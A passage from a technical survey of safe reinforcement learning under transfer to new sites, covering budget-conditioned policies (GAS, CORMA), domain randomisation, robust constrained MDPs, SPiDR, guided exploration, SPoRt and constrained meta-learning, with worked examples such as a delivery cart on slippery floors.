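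Training a policy at the new site would reveal the right multiplier, but it would defeat the purpose of the transfer. Feng and colleagues estimate it from the predictions for the source policies instead:

1. Set λ to zero.
2. Find the source policy with the highest V_r − λ(V_c − d), where V_r and V_c are its predicted total reward and cost at the new site.
3. Adjust λ by the usual rule, up if V_c is above the budget d and down if it is below.
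4. Return to step 2 with a smaller step size.

The paper's printed formula for step 3 uses the reward where the derivation requires the cost. In the example, λ rises while the fast policy wins and falls while the careful one wins, so it settles at 2.

At λ = 2 the two policies tie, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine which to use. The patrol example by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues had the same difficulty. Using the fast policy in a third of runs and the careful one in the rest would give an average cost of exactly 2 and an average reward of 16. If the limit were 0.5, no mixture of the two would meet it, and λ would grow without bound. The convergence proof therefore assumes that some mixture of the source policies meets the limit.

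SFT-CoP chooses an action in each state rather than one policy for the whole run, and it re-estimates λ as it runs. Feng and colleagues prove a bound on how far its choices fall short of the best policy for the new task. The bound grows with the differences between the tasks, the errors in the predictions and the error in λ. Because it applies to a single score that combines reward and cost, a policy could satisfy the bound while exceeding the budget if it earned enough extra reward.

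In three simulations, SFT-CoP generally had fewer failures than transfer methods that subtracted the cost from the reward or penalised variable returns. On a grid of four rooms, it also had fewer failures when λ was estimated than when it was fixed at 0 or 1, and re-estimating λ frequently worked better than doing so occasionally. Many of the remaining failures came from random exploration, and they almost stopped when the researchers switched it off.

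In these comparisons, the goals or the rewards for objects changed between tasks, while the unsafe regions and the threshold stayed the same. The results are therefore stronger evidence about transfer to new goals under the same limit than about transfer to new limits. SFT-CoP also needs a finite list of actions, so the researchers had to divide the simulated robots' continuous movements into a few fixed options.

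### Learning from records

More recent methods often train on existing records, which avoids running new trials at every budget. Many build on the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which predicts the next action using the type of network behind most language models. Each step in the records is labelled with the total reward and total cost over the rest of the run. At a new site, the user enters a target reward and a cost budget, and the system subtracts each step's reward and cost from them. For example, if the inputs are 100 and 20, a step with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1 changes them to 97 and 19.

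The target reward is a weak point. If a user asks for a reward of 100 with a budget of 5 and no recorded run combines the two, the network has nothing suitable to imitate. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two networks to address this. For a given state and budget, one estimates the highest reward in the records within that budget, and the other estimates the cost that came with it. The policy then aims for these estimates as well as the numbers the user entered.

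GAS uses a weighted average because taking the best recorded result would make its estimates depend on lucky runs. Results above the estimate count for more than results below it, for example nine times as much. When the researchers raised this ratio to 99, the policy exceeded its limits on a drone task. GAS also cuts the records into shorter segments so that it can learn from a good stretch in an otherwise poor run.

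Liu and colleagues tested the methods with tight budgets (10, 20 and 30 per cent of each task's maximum cost) and loose ones (70, 80 and 90 per cent). The table gives averages over eight tasks. Rewards are fractions of the highest reward in the records, and costs are fractions of the budget, so a cost above 1 is over the limit. CAPS switches between several policies according to the budget, while FISOR is designed for strict safety whatever the budget.

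| Method | Tight: reward | Tight: cost | Loose: reward | Loose: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CDT | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CAPS | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Under tight limits, GAS earned about as much reward as CDT at a much lower cost. GAS's average cost was within the limit on all 12 tasks in the full comparison, whereas CDT's exceeded it on eight. FISOR was very safe, but because it ignores the limit, it earned less than half as much reward as GAS at sites with loose limits.

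According to Liu and colleagues, GAS mainly selects good segments from safe records and can't yet build new safe runs by combining safe and unsafe ones. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains one policy for several budgets, but adds a Lagrangian-style cost penalty whose weight adjusts automatically.

### Several budgets at once

Many sites have more than one limit. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots with up to three limits: on collisions or leaving a permitted area, on driving too fast, and on driving too slowly. A loose limit on speeding may call for a high target reward while a tight limit on collisions calls for a low one.

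CORMA has a separate "expert" network for each limit, which predicts a suitable target reward from that limit's remaining budget. Another network, the router, decides how much weight each expert should have in the current state. The combined target is

R = Σ (α_i / v_i) μ_i / Σ (α_i / v_i),

where μ_i is the reward that expert i predicts, v_i is the variance of that prediction and α_i is the router's weight. If two experts with equal weights and variances predict 80 and 50, the target is 65. If the variance of the lower prediction is only a quarter as large, the target falls to 56. The target always lies between the predictions, so it can still be higher than the strictest limit calls for. A final network uses the target, the remaining budgets and the last 50 steps to choose an action.

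Ni and colleagues tested the method, without further training, on combinations of budgets absent from the training data. They compared it with CDT-MC, a version of CDT that takes several budgets as inputs, and with two modified versions of CORMA. Rewards are scaled so that 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest in the records. The cost is for the limit with the worst result, as a fraction of its budget.

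| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT-MC | 85.2 | 1.85 | 0 of 9 |
| CORMA without experts | 82.1 | 1.48 | 2 of 9 |
| CORMA with a transformer | 81.9 | 1.20 | 3 of 9 |
| CORMA | 82.4 | 0.97 | 9 of 9 |

CORMA's reward was less than 3 points below CDT-MC's, and it brought the worst cost from 85 per cent over budget to just under budget. However, each new combination of budgets differed from a training combination by at most 5 per cent, measured as a root mean square over the three budgets, so no single budget could differ by more than about 9 per cent. In a further test on one drone task, CORMA again met all three limits under a shift that Ni and colleagues call severe, which was at most 15 per cent by the same measure.

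Unfamiliar budgets also explain less of CDT-MC's failure than the table suggests. Even on combinations in the training data, it met all three limits in only one of 15 cases, so its main difficulty was handling three limits at all. CORMA met all three in 11 of those 15 cases, so its perfect score on the new combinations may be partly luck, especially as its cost on each task was between 0.94 and 0.99.

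Another experiment gives better evidence that CORMA does more than copy. Ni and colleagues removed every run that met all the limits of the target combination, so the network had no complete example to imitate. CORMA still met the limits on all 12 tasks, with an average cost of 0.97, while CDT-MC met them on one.

It is less clear how much history such a policy needs. On a driving task with a single limit, Liu and colleagues found that CDT gained no real advantage from a memory of ten steps instead of one. With three limits, Ni and colleagues found that lengthening the memory from 5 to 50 steps cut the average cost from 2.21 to 0.94. A transformer in the same role reached its lowest average cost, 1.15, with 30 steps and got worse with longer memories.

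### What a budget input leaves out

A budget input covers only the kinds of limit seen in training. If a hospital wants its delivery robot to be quiet at night, a policy trained with collision budgets has no input for noise. Successor features are more flexible, but they can't predict noise either unless it is among the recorded features. Even for the kinds of limit seen in training, the evidence is strongest for budgets between or close to those in the training data.

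The methods also assume familiar dynamics. Feng and colleagues require the same dynamics for all tasks, and the theoretical bound for CORMA assumes that they don't change. Suppose the delivery cart has a budget-conditioned policy and, given a budget of 2 at site A, drives just fast enough to use all of it. On the smoother floor at site B, where it slips three times as often, the same driving would use 6. Entering a budget of 0.67 instead would bring the total back to 2, but nobody could choose that number without first measuring the floor or learning about it from experience on site.

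Policies that track the remaining budget get some feedback during a run. At site B the budget input would fall faster than usual, and the cart might slow down, but only after it had slipped. If the cart exceeds its budget, the remaining budget becomes negative. The records contain no such values, because the future cost of a recorded run is never below zero. CCPO does not update its budget during a run, so it does not get this feedback.

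Meeting a budget on average does not limit the cost of any single episode, and the spread can be large. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which proposes another budget-conditioned method, reports an average cost of 0.97 with a spread of 1.33 on a robot button-pressing task. Since costs can't be negative, some of the averaged results must have been about twice the limit or more.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that only a budget of zero expresses the requirement never to enter an unsafe state. An operator could set the budget of a budget-conditioned policy to zero, but the tests give little reason to rely on the result, because the smallest budget that Yao and colleagues tried was 10 and the smallest in the GAS experiments was a tenth of the maximum cost. Ni and colleagues measure both cost and distance from the training data relative to the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

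## Training with a safety margin for unseen sites

A budget input can protect the delivery cart on site B's smoother floor only if someone measures the floor first. When nobody can measure or try out the new site, developers can train the policy for a range of possible sites and keep part of the budget in reserve.

### Domain randomisation

Developers usually prepare a policy for an unknown site through domain randomisation. They randomly vary simulator parameters such as friction, mass or latency, and train one policy across all the variants. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as making the range broad enough to include the real world. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to language models that use software tools. It replaces sensor noise with noisy text, changed dynamics with temporary tool failures, and visual clutter with irrelevant tools.

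An automatic version starts from measured real-world values and widens or narrows each range according to how well the policy performs at the edges of that range. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that this method still adapts only the parameters that someone chose to randomise, so varying the friction, for instance, gives a robot no practice with a worn motor.

Because the usual version limits only the average cost, many variants can be over budget. Suppose the cart trains on floors whose slip probabilities are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.03. Its average cost is 1.98, just within the budget of 2, but it exceeds the budget on every floor with a slip probability above 0.0202, almost half of them.

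Training on a wider range of settings doesn't necessarily help. In one study, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with throttle settings between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps to 0.1–0.9. The car broke its limit in the test simulator every time. The test simulator includes tyre forces that the training simulator leaves out, and changing the throttle range can't add them.

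### Planning for the worst site

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case. Let U, the uncertainty set, contain all the dynamics that the new site might have. The problem becomes

maximise min J_r(π, P) subject to max J_c(π, P) ≤ d,

where the minimum and the maximum each run over all dynamics P in U. A policy that meets this constraint is safe at every site in the set.

Suppose the cart's slip probability is proportional to its speed and lies between 0.01 and 0.03 at normal speed, depending on the floor. To stay within a budget of 2 on the worst floor, the cart must drive at 67 per cent of normal speed everywhere. It then uses only a third of its budget at site A, where it could have driven at twice normal speed.

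Robust CMDPs are hard to solve because the worst dynamics for reward and the worst dynamics for cost can differ. A rough floor slows the cart and reduces its deliveries, while a smooth floor makes it slip. The Lagrangian combines the reward from the rough floor with the cost from the smooth one, and no single floor produces both. Fixing the multiplier therefore doesn't reduce the problem to standard reinforcement learning, as it does for an ordinary CMDP.

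Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, show how training can get stuck as a result. They construct a problem with only two possible dynamics. Near a certain policy, any change that improves the objective under one of them raises the constrained cost under the other. The two gradients cancel, so training stops there even though a much better policy exists.

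Their remedy was to follow one gradient at a time, and they published a proof that this finds a nearly optimal policy. They later withdrew the proof in an erratum because one step was false. They also said there that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This is true even when the dynamics can vary independently for each state and action, a structure that makes robust planning manageable without constraints.

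*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any policy meets the limit. These results concern the hardest cases, so an approximate method may work well for a particular robot. But if training fails to find a safe policy, the developer may have no practical way to tell whether none exists or the algorithm missed one.

### SPiDR: adding uncertainty to the cost

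As and colleagues avoid the search for the worst dynamics. They keep domain randomisation and change only the cost. Their bound on the real cost, explained earlier, is the simulated cost plus a term for the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds an estimate of that second term to the cost at every step:

1. Draw a batch of simulated variants and, for each of them, an ensemble of n further variants.
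2. In each variant, let the policy choose an action a in state s, and simulate the next state, reward and cost as usual.
3. Simulate the same action from the same state under every member of the ensemble, which gives n alternative next states.
4. Calculate the disagreement v(s, a): the variance of these n states in each coordinate, summed over the coordinates.
5. Record c(s, a) + λ v(s, a) as the cost, and continue from the next state found in step 2.
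6. With any ordinary method for CMDPs, find the policy with the highest average reward whose average penalised cost is at most d.

λ sets the size of the margin and stays fixed, unlike the Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training. Suppose four ensemble members predict that a cart will slide 2, 4, 4 and 6 cm in a corner. The variance is 2, so with λ = 0.1 the corner adds 0.2 to the cost. If driving more slowly halves all four distances, the variance falls to 0.5 and the penalty to 0.05. The policy therefore learns to be careful where the simulators' predictions differ and can act normally elsewhere. When As and colleagues mapped this disagreement for a pole on a cart, it generally grew with the force of the action and peaked near the upright position, where a small push has large effects.

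### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem applies to an ideal penalty, which in every state and for every action is at least γL_C/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between the real dynamics and any simulated variant. With such a penalty, any policy that keeps its average penalised cost in simulation within the limit d also keeps its real cost within d, because the penalised cost is at least as large as the bound on the real cost. The proof assumes that the distance is finite, that L_C exists and that some policy meets the penalised limit.

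Developers can't calculate this penalty before deployment, any more than the bound itself, so the guarantee depends on whether λv is large enough to replace it. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest distance is at most

C₁ v(s, a) + C₂ ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

The last two terms shrink as the ensemble grows, but the second doesn't, because ε limits how far the real dynamics may lie from the average of the simulated ones. The proof also assumes a minimum spread among the simulated next states, so that v never gets close to zero. Under that assumption, a large enough λ can cover all four terms.

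Without it, the method can miss errors that all the variants share. If every variant leaves out a wet patch on the floor, for example, their predictions agree, v is close to zero and the policy gets almost no penalty there, whatever the value of λ. The real site therefore has to be close to the simulated ones, and the simulators have to disagree where they are wrong. The constants don't help a developer choose λ either, because they grow with the number of states, and a robot's states are continuous. On their conference poster, As and colleagues call the disagreement "a good heuristic", which is more accurate than calling it a "guarantee".

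### Two robots and six simulations

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on the race car and the four-legged robot, both of which had far exceeded their limits when trained with plain domain randomisation. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and faster collisions counted more towards its limit. The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, had to follow speed and turning commands while keeping its joints out of the outermost quarter of their range.

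SPiDR met the limit on both robots. The car also did better at its task with SPiDR, because the policies from plain randomisation drove faster and often overshot the goal. The walking robot completed all its trials with SPiDR without falling. With RAMU, an earlier robust method, it followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues think RAMU failed mainly because it trains in a single simulator, so plain randomisation is the fairer comparison. Each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the walking robot.

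In six simulated tasks, the test simulators differed from the training simulators in ways that randomisation had not covered. For example, a four-legged robot was tested with changes in friction and body density that were not in its training. SPiDR met the limit in all six tasks, and plain randomisation in none. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on four of them, but only SPiDR met the limit on the race car with tyre forces. In the three tasks used to test ensemble size, eight members were enough to meet the limit, and using up to 32 added little training time.

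Lowering the budget during training would be a simpler way to leave a margin. As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and zero. Both reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the limit. With a budget of zero, training didn't produce a policy that met the budget even in simulation. A lower budget also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, including in states where the simulator is accurate.

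### Training under disturbed actions

A developer can also prepare a policy for unfamiliar dynamics in a single simulator by interfering with its actions. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replace the action that the policy chooses with

(1 − α) × chosen action + α × disturbance.

The disturbance is either random noise or the output of a second policy trained to maximise cost. With α = 0.29, the robot carries out 71 per cent of its intended action plus 29 per cent of the disturbance. This resembles a change in dynamics, since a heavier robot also responds less to the same throttle. A third variant rewards the policy for acting more randomly.

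The theorem requires the two sites to have the same actions, so it doesn't cover a robot with different motors. The old site's budget must be no larger than the new one's. The policy must also be able to ignore any extra information at the new site, such as the position of a goal, without losing anything that affects future cost. If these conditions hold and the possible dynamics at the new site lie within some bounded set, there is a distance δ such that any policy that is safe for all dynamics within δ of the old site's is also safe throughout that set.

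This follows almost directly from the definition of δ, which is large enough to include every possible new site. The theorem doesn't give the value of α that makes a policy safe up to δ, and such a policy may not exist. Zubia and colleagues therefore tested different values of α in simulation.

The robot had to move around without touching obstacles in three tasks of increasing difficulty. The researchers varied its mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values, in 64 combinations. The table shows the expected cost in the worst combination after training with random noise.

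| Noise α | Task 1 (limit 5) | Task 2 (limit 8) | Task 3 (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 271.6 | 833.6 |

In the first task, noise of 0.23 or 0.29 made the robot safe in all 64 combinations. In the third, noise of 0.29 made the worst case considerably worse. Zubia and colleagues published worst-case costs for 45 policies across all three kinds of disturbance, and only the two from the first task met their cost limit. They warn that a single batch of policies can't show which α is best, and the uneven results support that warning. Disturbing the actions can make a policy much more robust, but a developer would have to test each trained policy across simulated dynamics to find out whether it did.

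These policies were also meant to act as guides, taking over when a new policy learning at the target site runs into trouble. In the second task, with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, a guide trained with noise kept the learner almost free of violations from the start. Other combinations went less well. In the worst of the 64, guided learners with a random element in their actions had 86 per cent more cost in their first round of training than learners without a guide, while guided learners without that element had 56 per cent less. A guide that does nothing is safe at almost any site but gives a learner little help.

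### Allowing for a slower controller

In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) calculate a margin for one difference between sites. In a cascade system, one part of the state drives another without being affected by it. For example, a drone's tilt determines how its position changes, but its position doesn't affect its tilt. Developers can train a policy in a simple model where the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly, but on the real drone a separate controller needs time to reach that tilt.

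Suppose that in the simple model the policy leaves the safe region with probability at most δ. The probability that the real drone stays inside it for the whole flight is then at least

1 − δ − L (e₀ + βD) / (1 − ρ).

Here e₀ is the average gap between actual and commanded tilt at the start, and ρ is the fraction of the gap that remains after each step. D is the total change in the commanded tilt over the flight, β determines how much each change adds to the gap, and L measures how strongly a gap affects the drone's next movement.

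With invented values of L = 0.05, e₀ = 0, β = 0.2, D = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the last term is 0.04. A developer who wants a 95 per cent chance of a safe flight would therefore need to train with δ = 0.01 instead of 0.05. With a slower controller, for which ρ = 0.9, the term rises to 0.2, and no choice of δ can guarantee more than an 80 per cent chance. D also grows with every manoeuvre, so the guarantee weakens on long flights.

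Rabiei and colleagues tested one policy with many controllers on a simulated drone whose goal lay at the edge of the safe region. For each controller, they ran 100 flights from different starting points. The drone left the safe region only with slow, poorly damped controllers. This is useful for transfer because it separates the policy from the hardware, so a new site can measure how well its own controller follows commands before running the policy. The result assumes that the simple model is otherwise exact, so it wouldn't cover wind that the model leaves out.

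### The price of caution

A larger margin always shrinks the set of permitted policies. If the cart's developers add an oily floor with a slip probability of 0.1 to the uncertainty set, the cart has to drive at 20 per cent of normal speed at every site, even those with no oil. If the set includes a floor where the cart's slip probability is above about 0.02 even at its lowest speed, no policy meets the limit.

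Han and Feng (2026) independently tested SPiDR in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*. They tested each method in 64 new environments, using a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 10 and a driving task with a limit of 20.

| Training method | Navigation: reward | Navigation: cost | Driving: reward | Driving: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
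| One simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| Disturbed observations | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng's method | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

On the navigation task, SPiDR reduced the cost by two thirds compared with domain randomisation but earned only about half as much reward. Its final cost was slightly above the limit, but the excess of 1.2 is smaller than the published spread of 1.65. Earlier tests by As and colleagues found that SPiDR met the limit on the same task with a milder change in dynamics. The driving rewards varied too much between runs for a firm comparison. Han and Feng observed that SPiDR sometimes avoided cost by stopping the robot altogether.

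Whether stopping is acceptable depends on the site. A wheeled robot can usually stand still safely, so in the tasks of Zubia and colleagues some policy always meets the limit, even if it is useless. Stopping is not a safe option for a drone in the air or a patient who needs insulin. If no policy can meet the limit with the required δ, Zubia and colleagues suggest finding the largest δ for which one can and accepting that some possible sites are not covered. As and colleagues suggest improving the simulator or learning cautiously on site.

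A safety margin can also reduce performance only slightly. On the real Go1 robot, SPiDR lost about as much performance between simulation and reality as plain randomisation did. How much the margin reduces performance depends on where the simulators disagree. The reduction is small if the policy can easily avoid the uncertain states, and large if the only way to the goal leads through them.

### Choosing the size of the margin

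None of these methods gives the right margin in advance. To choose λ, As and colleagues first measure the typical disagreement in simulation and pick a range of values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then run the policy with the largest λ on the real system and lower λ in steps until the real cost is close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, the robot respects its limit from the first run, but later trials are no longer zero-shot. If the first value is too small, the robot breaks its limit on the first run.

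A value of λ that works for one robot may be far too low or too high for another. As and colleagues found that 0.6 was enough for every range of motor strength they tried on a simulated pole-balancing task, while the real car needed 45. The disagreement is in squared units of the state, so λ depends on the units the developer uses for speeds and positions, as well as on how serious a deviation is.

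Han and Feng shrink the margin as the robot gains experience at the new site. A network estimates from recent transitions what kind of site it is and passes this estimate to the policy. At first the estimate is unreliable, so the policy chooses actions only by their predicted cost in the worst outcomes. As data accumulate, it gives more weight to ordinary outcomes, on a schedule worked out beforehand in simulation. On the navigation task, the average cost stayed below the limit throughout. Without the cautious start, the cost began above the limit and fell only as the estimate improved. The method still assumes that the real site lies within the range of the randomised simulators and that its dynamics don't change while the robot is learning them.

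## Learning at the new site without breaking its limits

The method of Han and Feng makes a robot less cautious as data about its new site accumulate, but the robot has to act there to collect them. Any method that adapts a policy on site has this problem, because collecting the data can cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. On the smoother floor at site B, the delivery cart's expected cost reaches its budget of 2 after about 111 steps, when it has slipped about three times. Three slips are still weak evidence that the floor has changed, because the cart would slip at least that often in about one in ten runs of 111 steps at site A.

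Methods for learning safely at a new site use something from the old site, such as a cap on force or a cautious policy, to limit harm from the start. A Lagrange multiplier can't do this, because it rises only after the policy has exceeded its limit.

### Limiting the damage from each mistake

In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) accept that a robot arm will make mistakes in a new place and limit the damage those mistakes can do. They assume that damage occurs only when the robot breaks a safety rule, such as tilting a cup too far, and that the worst damage is proportional to the torque, or turning force, of its motors. Let p be the fraction of time steps in which the robot breaks the rule and T_lim the largest torque its motors may apply. In suitable units, the expected damage is at most p × T_lim, which must stay below a limit D. The robot starts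 with T_lim below D, so the expected damage stays below D even if the robot breaks the rule at every step.

In each round the robot runs a few episodes and updates its policy, and the method then resets the torque limit:

T_lim = D / (p + Δ₁ + Δ₂).

Δ₁ is the probability that the old limit cut off an action. A higher limit would let those torques through, and the method assumes all of them are unsafe. Δ₂ is the share of the action probabilities that the policy update may have shifted, which the method also assumes is unsafe. With Held and colleagues' on-site settings, Δ₂ is about 0.13. If the robot broke the rule in 20 per cent of steps and the old limit cut off 10 per cent of its actions, a D of 0.5 would allow a torque of about 1.2 newton-metres. The torque limit can rise by at most 5 per cent per round.

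Held and colleagues trained a simulated arm to swirl a cup without spilling, then moved the policy to a simulated arm whose masses and damping were 10 to 100 times smaller. The method kept the expected damage below D, while an arm with a fixed limit of 3 newton-metres went well above D in the early rounds. Removing either Δ₁ or Δ₂ also led to violations. In some further trials, the measured damage exceeded D even with the full method. The researchers attribute this to estimating p from only five episodes per round, and it didn't happen with larger batches.

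On a real PR2 robot, the method stayed below the damage limit in all three runs. The robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds from a full cup in just over eight minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. Because of high friction, the real arm had to start at 1.8 newton-metres with a D of 1.3. It therefore began without worst-case protection, and would have exceeded the limit if it had broken the rule in more than 72 per cent of steps.

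The approach suits machines that do less harm when they use less force, which isn't true of a drone that needs thrust to stay in the air. The calculation also assumes that the robot visits much the same states before and after an update, so it can miss errors that compound.

### A guide that takes over

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, transfer a cautious policy, the guide, used only to keep a learner safe. The guide trains in a controlled environment where violations do no harm. It receives a signal for safety violations and a small reward for moving, but no task reward, so it learns to explore widely within the safety limit. The same guide can then help with many tasks.

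At the new site a second policy, the student, learns the task with help from the guide. The student earns a bonus of β log π_guide(a | s), which is higher for actions the guide would be likely to choose. The weight β is the student's own Lagrange multiplier, so the guide's influence grows while the student exceeds its cost limit and fades once it is safe. The student starts each episode, but as soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes control until the episode ends.

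Yang and colleagues prove that the guide meets the new site's limit if both sites have the same actions, the new limit is at least as loose as the old one, and everything that affects future cost works as it did in training. The proof covers a guide that runs alone, but a student may hand over in a situation the guide would never have reached, where the guide's expected cost could be higher. The method also can't enforce a limit that allows no violations, because the rescue starts only after a first cost.

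The researchers tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten training runs each. Only two of the methods they compared stayed within the limit throughout training: the student with a rescuing guide, and a method that relied on an expert already trained for the target task. A student that collected all its own data broke the limit early in training. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe but the student didn't learn a good, safe policy. Handing over control at a fixed rate did not keep training safe in the two harder tasks. Starting the student as a copy of a pre-trained policy brought no safety benefit and sometimes made learning harder.

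In all these tests, the guide's environment and the new site had the same dynamics, whereas Zubia and colleagues tested guides under changes in mass and friction.

### Limiting the change in each action's probability

Another way to limit the new policy is to keep it close to a safe one. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) requires that, in every state, the new policy be at most α times as likely as a safe base policy to take any given action. This gives a bound on the new policy's violations that is known before anyone runs it.

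The derivation starts from the probability of one particular run of T steps. It is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by

π(a_t | s_t) × P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. To compare the two policies, divide the run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy. The starting state and the dynamics P are the same in both, so they cancel. What remains is a product of T policy ratios, each at most α, so no run becomes more than α^T times as likely. Adding up all the runs that break the limit gives

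P_new(violation) ≤ α^T × P_base(violation).

With α = 1.05, T = 50 steps and a base violation probability of 0.0001, the factor is about 11.5 and the bound is about 0.0011. With 200 steps, the factor is about 17,000 and the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the violation probability.

The base policy's violation rate has to come from tests. About 30,000 episodes without a violation are needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001. But the tester doesn't have to restart the count after each update, because the bound applies to every policy within the ratio.

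At each step, the method enforces the ratio limit by replacing the new policy's action probabilities with the closest ones that satisfy it. The robot runs only this restricted policy, even during training. The base policy must be fairly random, because if it always took the same action in a state, the new policy could take no other action there.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. They used about 10,000 episodes to calculate an upper bound of 0.9 per cent on the base policy's failure rate. Increasing α to 1.12 raised the bound to about 10 per cent but shortened the average trip only from 14.0 to 13.7 steps. At an α of about 1.25, the bound reached 100 per cent.

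The robot failed much less often than that. Over the same range of α, upper estimates of its failure rate from 1,000 test episodes stayed around 2.5 per cent. A policy trained under the restriction stayed at that level even with α = 100, and its average trip took 12.0 steps. A policy that first learned to drive straight at the goal and was restricted only afterwards failed far more often at α = 100. The restriction therefore seems useful well beyond the point where the bound becomes meaningless, but an operator who uses it there is relying on tests rather than the proof.

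The dynamics cancel only if they are the same in the tests and in use, so the base policy has to be safe at the new site. Cloete and colleagues also prove a version for changed dynamics, in which α must bound the combined ratio of the policies and the dynamics, but this is rarely practical. For example, the delivery cart is three times as likely to slip at site B as at site A, so α would have to be at least 3, and the factor would be at least 59,049 after ten steps. If something can happen at the new site that never happened at the old one, no value of α is large enough.

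### Choosing among policies prepared in simulation

Meta-reinforcement learning trains on many related tasks so that a new one takes less data to learn. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first guarantees for a version with safety limits. Their bounds on violations get tighter as the tasks become more alike. The bounds hold on average over tasks, so a single task can still exceed its limits by a lot.

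In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) require every policy that runs at the new site to meet the limit there. They assume that the new site comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and that a single policy could meet the limit at every possible site by a margin of ξ.

In simulation, the method draws many sites and keeps a smaller collection, chosen so that almost any site from the distribution is close to one in the collection. It computes a nearly optimal policy for each of these, and one cautious policy that is safe at all of them. It also stores the reward and cost that each site's own policy and the cautious policy should produce there. Learning at the real site then goes as follows:

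1. Take the policy with the highest predicted reward as the candidate.
2. Before each episode, choose the candidate with probability w and the cautious policy otherwise. At first w is zero.
3. Compare the average reward and cost so far with the predictions for this mixture. If they differ by more than chance and a small modelling error can explain, discard the candidate and return to step 1.
4. If they still agree after enough episodes, raise w and repeat from step 2.

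The comparison is informative even while w is zero, because the cautious policy's own results can differ between sites. The first increase in w is small. With a discount factor of 0.9, costs between −1 and 1 per step and a cautious policy that is 1 under budget, w rises to less than 5 per cent. Later increases bring w close to 1 if the candidate keeps matching its predictions.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the method runs meets the limit. The limit is again on expected cost, averaged over the random choice of policy, so an episode that uses the candidate can still far exceed it. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) aims for the stricter goal of staying safe in every state. It examines which combinations of physical state and information about the task an agent can reach without losing the ability to stay safe.

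The number of samples that Ni and Kamgarpour's method needs from the real site is proportional to

C / (ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵),

leaving out logarithms. Here ε is the tolerated shortfall in reward and C is the number of simulated sites needed to cover the distribution. Halving the safety margin ξ therefore quadruples the data needed. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that in the hardest cases no algorithm can do substantially better. C is small if the possible sites are much alike, but it can grow exponentially with the number of properties that vary, and then the preparation in simulation brings little benefit.

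The theory also requires a lot of simulation. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, and training starts by drawing ln²(δ)/δ² simulated sites. If C is 100, a guarantee that holds with at least 95 per cent probability requires about 95 million simulated sites.

The experiment was much smaller, with an agent crossing a seven-by-seven grid that contained hazardous cells. The sites differed only in how often a random move replaced the intended one. The best route is a short one between the hazards when random moves are rare, and a longer one along the edge when they are common. Ni and Kamgarpour compared their method with three others at ten new sites, starting all four from the same cautious policy. The new method learned faster, losing about half as much reward during learning as the best of the others. All four stayed within the limit while they learned, so the experiment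 does not show an advantage in safety.

A cautious policy was also easy to find for this grid, because a policy that is safe at the noisiest site is safe at all the others. When sites differ in several ways, there may be no single worst site to train for.

### Adapting with fixed parameters

Some devices can run a network but can't train one. In-context reinforcement learning lets such a device adapt without changing the network's parameters. The network receives a record of its earlier actions at the site and their results, and its choices change as the record grows. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds safety limits to this approach in a method called SCARED.

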